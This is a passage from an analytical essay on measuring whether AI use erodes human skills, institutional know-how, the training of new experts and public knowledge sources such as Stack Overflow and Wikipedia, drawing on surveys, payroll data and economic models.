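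Researchers can learn more from these infrequent surveys by following people born in the same year from the student survey to the adult one, as Avvisati does in *PISA meets PIAAC*. Students who were 15 in 2025 will be about 23 in 2033, when an adult survey could show whether they had caught up with earlier generations or had never acquired the skills.

### Could a survey detect the loss?

Suppose that a third of students rely heavily on AI and that each of them loses 0.1 standard deviations, or 10 points on PISA's scale. This is about half a year of schooling. If nobody else is affected, the average falls by:

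⅓ × 10 ≈ 3.3 points

In the 35 OECD countries with comparable results, the average PISA science score fell from 487 in 2022 to 484 in 2025, and the OECD could not rule out that the drop was due to chance. With so many students tested, sampling error in the combined average is probably well under a point. Most of the remaining uncertainty is link error, which the OECD cannot reduce by testing more students.

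Sampling error matters more within a single country. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so 5,619 pupils from 183 schools provide less information than 5,619 chosen independently. England's science average was 9 points higher in 2025 than in 2018, but the difference was not statistically significant. Heavy AI use by a third of pupils would lower the average by 9 points only if it lowered each of their scores by 27 points, which is well over a year of schooling.

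These calculations assume that participants are representative. The OECD warned that incomplete responses from schools could have biased the US results in either direction (Chalkbeat, *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline*, 2026).

A stable average is therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless. Comparing heavy and light users within the same test would make the loss easier to detect, because the difference would be 10 points instead of 3.3 and link error would largely cancel. But the two groups would still differ in other ways.

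### Literacy, numeracy and judgement

Literacy and numeracy are necessary for judgement, but they are only part of it. According to Schleicher, literacy in the adult survey includes evaluating and reflecting on a text as well as understanding it. In PISA's science test, students have to spot flawed interpretations and decide whether a source is credible. People who cannot do these things will struggle to check an AI's work in any field, so a large fall in scores would be a serious warning.

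Stable scores would be less informative, because people can lose specialized skills while keeping general ones. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after years with an automated system could presumably still read and count as well as before. An engineer who has to work out why a turbine is vibrating needs to know about turbines, which no general survey tests. The surveys also don't test whether people can notice a question nobody has asked them, which someone overseeing an AI often has to do.

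An average can also hide changes that affect some parts of society more than others. In science, the scores of the top tenth of students have held steady since 2006, while those of the bottom tenth are at their lowest level on record. A country in this position might still produce enough experts to build and interpret AI systems, but more of its citizens would struggle to challenge an official decision made with AI.

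About six in ten students said their lessons had required them to assess AI-generated information, but PISA 2025 did not test how well they could do it. The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029, which should come closer to measuring judgement.

### A yearly panel with and without AI

A better instrument would be a panel survey of the same people every year. With participants' permission, researchers would collect basic records of their AI use, since people often misremember how much they use an app. Participants would then do short, realistic tasks, such as checking a household budget, comparing two medical treatments or finding the weak point in a policy proposal.

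Each person would do some randomly chosen tasks alone and the rest with an AI assistant. In a few of the assisted tasks, the assistant would give a wrong answer prepared by the researchers. The panel would measure unaided performance, assisted performance, the detection rate and the false rejection rate for the same people. If unaided scores fell while the detection rate stayed steady, people would be losing the ability to do the work but could still supervise it. A fall in the detection rate would be more alarming, even if assisted scores were rising because the AI had improved.

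Following the same people also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, as in PISA, and a correlation of 0.8 between two successive tests. Changes in score then have a standard deviation of only about 63 points, because most of the differences between people persist. If a third of participants are heavy AI users and their scores fall by 10 points more than everyone else's, a panel of about 1,400 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a shorter test and a correlation of 0.6, the panel would need about 2,800 people.

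Comparing changes in the panel's scores removes the effect of any fixed difference between heavy and light users, and of any drift in test difficulty that affects both groups equally. But someone whose concentration is failing because of illness or stress may turn to AI for help, which would make it look as if AI had caused the decline. Researchers could check whether AI use rose before scores fell or only afterwards. For stronger evidence, they could pay a random group of participants to do certain tasks without AI for several months and see whether their unaided scores improved.

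Besides changing the tasks each year, researchers running the panel would have to recruit some new people for comparison, because regular participants would get better at taking the test. They should not tell participants which errors they missed, because this would train participants to be more careful than the rest of the population. They would also have to keep one version of the assistant unchanged, so they could tell whether assisted scores rose because people had become better at using AI or just because the AI had improved.

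Countries that already run household panels could add these tasks fairly cheaply. Starting soon would be best, while there are still enough light users of AI to compare with. By 2025, only 14% of students in OECD countries said they never or almost never used AI for any of the schoolwork purposes that PISA asked about.

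## Measuring institutional know-how and the training of experts

Skill surveys test people one at a time, so they cannot measure institutional know-how or show whether newcomers are learning from experienced colleagues. Economists were trying to measure such know-how long before modern AI, mostly in factories.

### Estimating how fast an organisation forgets

Factories usually need fewer hours of labour per unit as they build more units. Economists explain this with an experience stock, K, which grows with output and shrinks as the organisation forgets:

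K(t) = d × K(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here q is the number of units built in a month, and d is the share of the previous month's stock that the organisation retains. If d is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and K is the total number of units it has ever built.

Nobody can observe K directly. Economists typically assume that hours per unit fall by a fixed percentage whenever K doubles, then look for the value of d that best fits the factory's records. If a factory needs more hours per unit after a slow year than it did before, the best fit will usually be a d below 1.

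Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this method to American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly, so a yard's total past output greatly overstated the knowledge it retained. Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner put retention at about 96% a month. At that rate, about 61% (0.96¹²) would remain after a year without practice. Small differences in the monthly rate matter a lot, since 99% would leave 89% after a year and 75% would leave only 3%.

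Losing 39% of the experience stock K would raise hours per unit by only about 17%, under the common rule of thumb that hours per unit fall by 20% with each doubling of K.

Later work casts doubt on how much these organisations forgot. Thompson (2007) re-examined the shipyards using data from the US National Archives, which made it possible to account for changes in the mix of ships. The estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". The Minneapolis Fed describes research on the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, around the time of labour strikes. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and soon returned to normal, apparently because supervisors and managers kept working and retained the knowledge. This is weak evidence against Benkard, because at a retention rate of 96% a month, even a complete three-month stop would raise hours per unit by only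 about 4%. But it suggests that an organisation can keep its know-how while many of its workers are away, if their supervisors still know the job.

The formula is useful for thinking about AI, even though no single value of d is reliable. At a steady rate of work, K settles at q ÷ (1 − d), which is 25 months' worth of output when d is 0.96. For an office whose staff decide 100 cases a month, K would be 2,500, even if the office had existed for decades. If AI took over 80 of those cases and staff learned nothing from them, K would fall to about 1,725 after one year and 1,250 after two, and would eventually level off at 500. In practice, staff would learn something from reviewing the AI's cases, so K would fall less.

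Researchers could not estimate d for such an office from its ordinary costs, because improvements in the AI would hide what the staff had forgotten. They would have to time and test staff with the AI switched off.

### Fogbank

An institution can lose know-how when its experts leave and it has kept few written records. The US government stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads, around the end of the Cold War and dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot facility. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left by then and that NNSA had kept few records of the process.

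Staff reconstructed the process from surviving records. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that the new Fogbank was purer than the old. The warheads needed one of the old material's impurities, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back.

In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe but conceded that losing experienced staff had complicated the work. NNSA could have kept the recipe and still had trouble with impurities, because a recipe contains the steps its writers thought important, and the original workers may never have known that the impurity mattered. An AI system trained on the same records would also lack that information.

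The trouble with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, but these figures reflect more than lost know-how. Only $22 million went on fixing production, while the rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping an assembly plant on standby. GAO put much of the blame on management and noted that the new plant opened about a year late, almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. Fogbank also required a new factory, whereas a ministry that stopped using AI would mostly need people.

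The Fogbank case suggests that an organisation could test its records by giving them to competent people who have never done the task and watching where they get stuck. It could then ask the remaining experts to fill the gaps. Counting the documents would show very little about whether a newcomer could do the task from them.

### How automation changes who learns from whom

The know-how missing from such records is called tacit knowledge, practical skill that people cannot fully put into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how it passes from one generation to the next. Everyone in the model works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks. The novices learn by working alongside the expert, and in the next period they are exactly as skilled as that expert was.

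Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert needs five novices to produce anything. Novices want to learn from the best, so the top 20 experts employ all of them. Then machines take over some of the routine work, and each expert needs only four novices. The top 25 experts can now produce, including five who could not attract novices before. Output rises at once, because the machines do routine tasks better and more experts are working. Every novice still has a job, but a fifth of them are now learning from worse experts than any novice learned from before, and in the next period they will be worse mentors themselves.

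The effect on growth depends on how skill is distributed. If a few experts are far better than the rest, in the pattern called a Pareto distribution, each generation's skill is the previous generation's multiplied by:

n^(1/θ)

where n is the number of novices per expert and θ is higher when outstanding experts are rarer. Taking θ = 4 as an illustration, skill grows by 50% per generation with five novices per expert and by 41% with four. Over 30 years, this is the difference between growing by about 1.35% and 1.15% a year. Few people would notice that in any one year, but it would continue for as long as each expert trained fewer novices.

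In Ide's model, novices would gain a lot from a place with a top expert but cannot pay for one. They have no savings, and banks will not lend against a skill that they can neither verify nor repossess. Novices can offer only their labour, and automation has reduced how much of it top experts need.

Automation can also help in the model. If AI saves experts enough time on supervision, each can take on more projects and more novices in total, so the best skills spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but calls that evidence preliminary.

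The model's most doubtful assumption is that novices learn only by working beside experts. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues at a large American firm, where younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But the customer support agents in the study Tsipursky describes seem to have learned from an AI assistant's suggestions. If AI can pass on some tacit knowledge, the model overstates the loss.

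The model implies that training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Besides counting these jobs, a firm or professional body would need to record which experts its juniors work with and for how many hours a week.

### Junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI

The best evidence on the number of junior jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, updating a paper first released in August 2025) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

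Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures were calculated differently, adjusting for events at individual firms, so they are not comparable.

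Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed group grew. Firms reduced their young workforce mostly by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. This last finding relies on the Anthropic Economic Index's categories, so it shares their weaknesses.

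Critics have asked whether higher interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does, and whether the timing fits. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why the fall is concentrated among beginners. The shortfall also kept widening long after rates peaked. The timing is harder to settle because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some periods before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, though by November 2022 the exposed ones had returned to roughly their earlier relative position.

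Two other weaknesses matter at least as much. The shortfall shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of education, so something other than AI may be hurting young graduates, although AI might also do its damage by replacing what people learn at university. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, and researchers using other data have reached a range of results. It seems fairly clear that fewer young people are starting careers in exposed occupations at the firms ADP covers. AI is a plausible cause, but how much it has contributed is unknown.

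Hiring is a leading indicator of the number of experts. If the profession of 3,000 in the earlier example recruited 81 people a year instead of 100, it would shrink by only about 3% in five years and take 30 years to shrink by the full 19%. Hiring is also fairly easy to track, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes updated payroll figures by experience and exposure to AI.

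Measuring the training of experts does not determine how many experts governments need. If AI makes each radiologist twice as productive, a country might reasonably train fewer of them, but it would then have too few to read every scan without AI. The right number depends on which functions people must be able to take back from AI, and each organisation has to work that out for itself.

### Staffing indicators

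Most firms and public agencies already hold personnel records they could use to track their supply of experts, but the obvious statistics can easily mislead them. In a hypothetical office of 100 people, four join every year, stay for 25 years and retire. The office then buys an AI system and stops hiring for five years.

| | Before | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 80 |
| Less than five years' service | 20 | 0 |
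| At least ten years' service | 60 | 60 |
| Average tenure | 12.5 years | 15 years |
| Share within five years of retirement | 20% | 25% |

The ratio of juniors (under five years) to seniors (at least ten) is a better warning sign than average tenure or the number of senior staff. It falls by about a fifth of its original value in each year of the freeze, while the office looks more experienced because average tenure has risen and the number of seniors has not fallen. But the ratio can also mislead. If 20 of the 60 seniors had retired early and the office had kept all its juniors, the ratio would have risen from 0.33 to 0.5, even though the office had lost a third of its seniors.

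A more reliable measure is the number of staff who become fully qualified each year compared with the number of qualified staff who leave. An agency with 100 experts who each serve for 20 years loses five a year. If half its trainees leave before they qualify, it has to hire ten trainees a year to keep 100 experts. The agency would have to test people without AI to decide who is qualified, since a promotion may only show that they work well with it.

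The share of staff close to retirement is a useful measure where skills take many years to learn. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) reported that about 37% of workers with critical skills at American nuclear weapons facilities were at or near retirement age, and raised the question of whether they would have time to pass on what they knew. The figure needs to be read alongside recruitment, because an agency with many older experts and many good trainees may be in no danger of losing those skills.

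The share of work done by contractors measures something different from the share done by AI, because contractors' skills are still human skills. Contractors run all eight of the weapons facilities that GAO examined. The risk is that the agency can no longer judge what it is buying. In the refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb, the Air Force officer who should have checked NNSA's work lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so, Air Force officials told GAO. That officer never alerted the Air Force to serious concerns about the testing, and the Air Force did not object until most of the tests were over. The share of work handed to contractors or AI is therefore worth reporting together with the number of the agency's own staff who can evaluate that work.

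The most direct staffing figure is the number of people who can perform a critical function without AI. An agency might list 20 of these functions, such as setting a flood warning level or restarting a water treatment plant by hand, and for each one count only the people who have done it unaided in the past year. If each qualified person has an 80% chance of being available on a given day, the chance that nobody is available is 4% with two people and 0.16% with four. This calculation assumes that absences are independent, so it understates the risk if the staff all trained together and will retire in the same year, or if an epidemic keeps them all at home.

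Surveys of executives are cheaper than these other measures but much less useful. Executives are often far from the work, and they have reasons to sound confident about both their staff and their investment in AI. NNSA, for example, dropped an early idea for a substitute for Fogbank because it had made the original before and was confident that it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme warned that this assumption is often wrong. A survey of its managers in 2000 would presumably have recorded their confidence. Executive surveys can still help show what firms intend to do, including whom they plan to hire, but payroll records are better evidence of what they did.

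### Restoration drills

An organisation can test most of these things together by switching off the AI and measuring how long its staff take to restore the function by hand. To make the results comparable from year to year, it has to define in advance what counts as restored, for example 90% of the normal volume with no more than the usual rate of serious errors. It also has to decide how long an interruption it could tolerate, since three days is fine for processing pension applications but not for dispatching ambulances.

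When an agency has to work without AI, the number of cases its staff can decide can matter more than their skill. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a day, and its 150 caseworkers can each decide four. They clear 600, so the backlog grows by 400 a day, and the agency never restores its service, however good each decision is. A short drill with a few volunteers would not reveal this shortfall.

Agencies can limit the danger to the public from drills without the AI by using copies of closed cases, or by letting the AI run in the background where staff cannot see its output. They should also run some drills with only the people hired since the AI arrived, because longer-serving staff may get the group through a drill using skills they learned before then. As with tests of individuals, some drills should be unannounced.

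Drills are also easy to cut. NNSA had planned to practise making Fogbank on a small scale in its pilot plant while it built the new plant. It did some of this work and learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. But it moved funds to more urgent programmes, ran out of money for the pilot work after 2003, and did less of it than planned. A government that wanted regular drills would probably have to require them and set money aside.

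### Asking people to explain their work

Drills suit work that people can do by hand, but they are of little use for research, where the goal may be a result that nobody could reach without AI. An institution can still check that somebody understands the result. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, began doing this for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let authors solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The organisers worried about talks by people who could not answer basic questions.

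STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require every paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Papers without a video count as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

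The rule tests understanding directly, but leniently. An author could rehearse a script written by AI, and nobody asks questions. Only one author has to appear, so the others may not understand the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. If the programme committee's 99 members divided the 25-minute talks evenly, each would watch about seven hours of video, which seems manageable for a test that can get a paper rejected.

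A stricter version would take a random sample of papers, ask their authors live questions, and score the answers. Repeating this every year would show the share of a field's new results that at least one of their authors can explain. STOC's rule will not produce this figure, because the videos stay private and no one is scoring them on a common scale.

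## Measuring the public stock of human knowledge

Much of what people know at work comes from public sources outside their organisation, such as textbooks, research papers, encyclopaedias and online forums. People often add to these sources as a by-product of solving their own problems. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what could happen to this shared knowledge if AI solves those problems for them.

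### From private answers to public knowledge

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a certain kind of software fault arises. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as why one company's server keeps crashing. An engineer who investigates the crash gains both kinds. But as MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) points out, she benefits mainly from fixing her own system, while a public write-up would mostly help strangers. So she investigates only as much as her own problem requires.

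If an AI can accurately tell someone what is wrong with her server, she has less reason to investigate. She is better off today, but her investigation would also have added a little to public knowledge. When thousands of people make the same choice, the public stock of knowledge shrinks. Facts about any one server then become harder to interpret, so people learn less from investigating and do even less of it.

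The stock changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

1/X(t + 1) = 1/(X(t) + c) + s

X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by its precision, so 1/X indicates how far off people's shared beliefs about the world are likely to be. The public contribution, c, makes these beliefs more accurate. The world also changes, as new diseases appear and new software replaces old, and s is the error this adds each period. If people stopped contributing, X would gradually fall towards zero even if nobody forgot anything.

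The stock settles where contributions just offset the changes in the world. With s = 0.1, it settles at these levels:

| Public contribution per period (c) | Long-run stock (X) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |

Halving c from 2 to 1 therefore lowers the stock by about a quarter, and half of that fall happens in the first period. The units are arbitrary, because Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities from data.

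### When the stock collapses

The table assumes that people's contributions stay constant as the stock shrinks. In the model, people contribute less as it shrinks, and whether the stock collapses depends on how much less.

When the stock X is already small, keeping it steady takes a contribution of about s × X², so half the stock needs only a quarter of the contribution. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so it falls by 29% when the stock halves. The stock then recovers only if people's effort elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, is below 4. With an elasticity of 3, effort drops to about 35% of its earlier level (0.71³), which is more than the 25% needed. With an elasticity of 5, effort drops to about 18%, and the stock keeps shrinking.

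If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces society's general knowledge but does not destroy it. If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on whether the AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above the threshold, a society loses all its general knowledge regardless of how much it starts with.

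AI advice can still be good for people overall. In the model, welfare rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a point and then declines, because improving already good advice adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm than the last. Where collapse is possible and people pool their knowledge very widely, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A government aiming for it would have little room for error, especially because nobody knows where either level lies.

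Acemoglu and colleagues consider withholding AI advice until the public stock of knowledge has recovered, then permanently capping the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no developer has an incentive to make its product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a cap. Both teams favour better ways of pooling human knowledge, which improve welfare in the model whatever the elasticity.

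### Turning the model into measurements

The public contribution is roughly the product of three things:

c = active contributors × contributions per person × new knowledge per contribution

The total written on a forum with 1,000 members falls by half if each member writes half as much or if 500 leave. Kallel and El Louadi argue that collapse would come mainly from people giving up whole kinds of public contribution, which would not show up in an average per active member. A forum could track this by reporting, for each subject, the share of last year's contributors who posted nothing this year.

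The last factor is novelty. A question that somebody has already answered adds almost nothing to the stock, so a forum could lose many posts without losing much knowledge. Measuring the remaining quantity, how strongly people's effort responds to the accuracy of AI, requires observing what they do as the AI arrives or improves.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, provides the clearest evidence so far. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to replace. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese, whose users mostly lived where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at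 advanced mathematics. The paper subtracts the change at these sites from the change at Stack Overflow, a method called difference-in-differences. By this measure, posts on Stack Overflow were down by about 25% six months after ChatGPT's release, and by 15% on average over the six months.

The decline went beyond poor or basic posts. Readers' votes on posts hardly changed, and people with more than 100 earlier posts cut back about as much as newcomers did. However, *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which newer users accounted for most of the decline and experienced contributors stayed. The disagreement matters because experts supply good answers now, and losing newcomers may leave the site with fewer experts later.

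Any such estimate depends on the comparison group. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 subreddits where people seek practical information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby subreddits. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of posts in the informational subreddits rose 5.1% from the same months a year earlier, relative to the hobby subreddits. The confidence interval excluded a decline of more than 3.4%.

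Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. The results for informational communities ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%, so the 3.4% limit is probably too tight. The same test shows how easily researchers can mistake an existing trend for an effect of AI. Posts in communities devoted to idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year.

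The earlier gradual decline in Stack Overflow questions cannot explain how far they have fallen since 2022. Fernandez's *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026* (2026) uses figures from the site's public database, which show that questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 8% a year. At that rate there would have been about 1.05 million in 2025, but there were 109,000. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in the peak month of March 2014. No comparison group covers the whole period, so the exact share of the fall due to AI is unknown. Still, AI assistants that answer programmers inside their coding software are by far the most plausible cause.

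### Which questions disappeared

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT's release to 7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

Advanced questions make up a larger share than before because they have declined less than easier ones, but people now ask far fewer of them. If the whole site had the same mix as Python, people asked about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and at most 59,000 in 2025. This decline weakens the hopeful reading of the rising share, that AI now handles the routine questions while people still work through the hard ones in public.

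Difficulty is also an imperfect measure of novelty. People may have asked a hard question many times before, while a beginner's question about a new tool may be the first of its kind. Han and colleagues come closer to measuring novelty by comparing subjects. After ChatGPT's release, the subjects people had previously asked about most made up a smaller share of questions, and rarely discussed subjects made up a larger share. For example, the share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface grew almost 19-fold, though only to 0.15%. A more direct measure would compare each question with all earlier questions and count those with no close match. It should report the number of these questions as well as their share, for the same reason.

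### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's contributors have reacted much less to AI. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the languages it covered. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) followed the English edition from 2001 to July 2025. It found that editors' participation in discussion and governance had declined relative to their work on articles, and that a shrinking core of editors was doing more of the governance. It found little evidence that AI had altered these trends.

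Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for a smaller effect by comparing articles within Wikipedia. They had GPT-3.5 write versions of about 2,200 popular, recently created articles and measured how closely each version resembled the original. After ChatGPT's release, articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others during their first six months. Their relative loss of about seven edits a month could be due to chance, and there was no clear effect on edits to older articles. The study is weak evidence that ChatGPT drove people away, because activity on the easily imitated articles barely changed and the gap came mostly from gains in views and edits on the other articles.

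There is better evidence that AI reduces the number of readers. Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results by default in the United States in May 2024, but not yet in Germany or France. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. By the end of 2024, the summaries had reduced visits from search engines to the English articles by about 5%, or 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger.

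Wikipedia's total readership has also fallen. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. An article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2026), cites an estimate that monthly visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, though the article expresses doubt that AI summaries are the main reason.

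Readership could be a leading indicator of contributions, because Wikipedia recruits editors from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. So far the drop in readers has not led to a clear drop in editing.

The two sites probably differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. People who post a question on Stack Overflow usually need the answer, so they have no reason to post if an AI supplies it. Someone who edits an article on a medieval battle rarely needs anything from it. If this is right, the model applies best where people create public knowledge while trying to meet their own needs, and Stack Overflow's collapse is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere.

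Counts of contributions also have to exclude those written by AI. Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT's release, and English Wikipedia blocked AI-written content in March 2026, but neither can enforce its rule perfectly. Ibrahim and Zaki used detection software on Reddit posts and estimated that the share written by AI had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. A difference that small could not hide a large decline in human comments. However, the detectors could not reliably recognise comments written by some newer models, so a decline in human answers on Reddit could still go undetected.

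### Whether the reasoning has moved or stopped

Programmers who no longer post in public may still be working through problems in private chats or on internal company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi say the central difficulty in testing the model is distinguishing this move to private channels from real erosion.

Whether people move their discussions to private channels or ask an AI instead, the public can't find or correct the solutions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that a conversation with a chatbot belongs to the company that runs it, which can learn from it while the public and competitors cannot. But moving discussions to private channels does less harm to decision-making capacity than replacing them with AI. Engineers who discuss a fault on an internal wiki are still practising diagnosis and could publish their solutions again. Those who accept an AI's repair without understanding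 it may lose the ability to diagnose faults themselves.

Researchers could detect some relocation of contributions by counting them at several public venues at once, such as forums, code repositories and software manuals. Contributions at private venues are harder to count because researchers need the owners' permission. An AI company could use its transcripts to estimate how often users work out something that no public source explains, and how often they simply accept the AI's answer.

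Kallel and El Louadi also propose tracking the quality of the AI's answers, which they expect to decline once the public knowledge behind them has shrunk. This would test their version of the model better than the original by Acemoglu and colleagues, which treats the accuracy of AI advice as fixed. In the original, the AI could go on giving accurate advice that people no longer know enough to use.

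### Knowledge that AI produces

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is no longer true. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite an AI search that found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures gave biologists everywhere new structures and hypotheses to work with.

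Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of the model, which adds the AI's contribution, a, to the human one:

1/X(t + 1) = 1/(X(t) + c + a) + s

If people's contribution falls from 2 to 1 and AI supplies the missing 1, the stock stays at 3.6. If people contribute nothing and AI contributes 0.5, the stock settles at 2.0 instead of falling to zero. AI could increase the stock if it added more than it discouraged people from adding. It may also let people contribute more with the same effort, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest.

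This is the most serious objection to the prediction of collapse, but it is stronger in some fields than in others. A computer can check a proof, so AI can add reliable mathematics quickly. No comparable check exists for claims about how to run a school or whether a welfare policy treats people fairly, which are the kinds of questions governments have to decide. New knowledge also contributes to human decision-making only if some people understand it, so it would help to count how often people simplify, correct or build on results that AI publishes.

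### People who keep learning anyway

Another objection is that professionals will not stop learning because a machine gives good answers. Doctors and engineers need licences, may be liable for mistakes and often care about their work for its own sake. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training makes effort less elastic, which could keep the elasticity below the threshold of 4 in a profession such as medicine. The profession would then avoid collapse but still end up with less general knowledge.

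Licensing rules also protect learning better than sharing, because a doctor can complete all her required training and still stop writing up unusual cases. If Kallel and El Louadi are right about professional norms, contributions should fall much less in licensed professions than in unlicensed fields such as programming. Medical journals could start testing this by tracking how many case reports doctors submit.

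In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that the model leaves out older experts. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only for private benefit, but real societies include people with decades of experience who devote much of their effort to teaching others. AI advice does not remove their reason to teach. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies help raise and teach children after they can no longer have their own.

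Mathematically, these experts have the same effect as the AI's contribution, because they add knowledge even when nobody else does. As Robbins says, this prevents the stock from falling to zero, but what remains may be small. In the earlier example, experts who contributed 0.1 per period would sustain a stock of 0.95, about a quarter of the original 3.6. The experts will also need successors, and Ide's model of mentoring suggests that automation could leave fewer of them. Stack Overflow is also discouraging if del Rio-Chanona and colleagues are right that its most experienced members cut back as much as its beginners, though many of those members may have been there for their own work and not to teach.

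### Estimating how strongly effort responds to AI

All of these arguments would be easier to settle if somebody had measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI. Kallel and El Louadi propose using the fact that organisations introduce AI assistants at different times. Researchers would record each team's public contributions before and after it received an assistant and compare the change with that in teams still waiting for one. They would then calculate:

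response to accuracy = percentage fall in contributions ÷ percentage rise in AI accuracy

If a 10% rise in accuracy led to a 20% fall in contributions, the response would be 2. Researchers would have to separate people who contributed less from those who stopped altogether. They could also record how many hours people worked and how many decisions they made without the AI, since public contributions are only one sign of effort.

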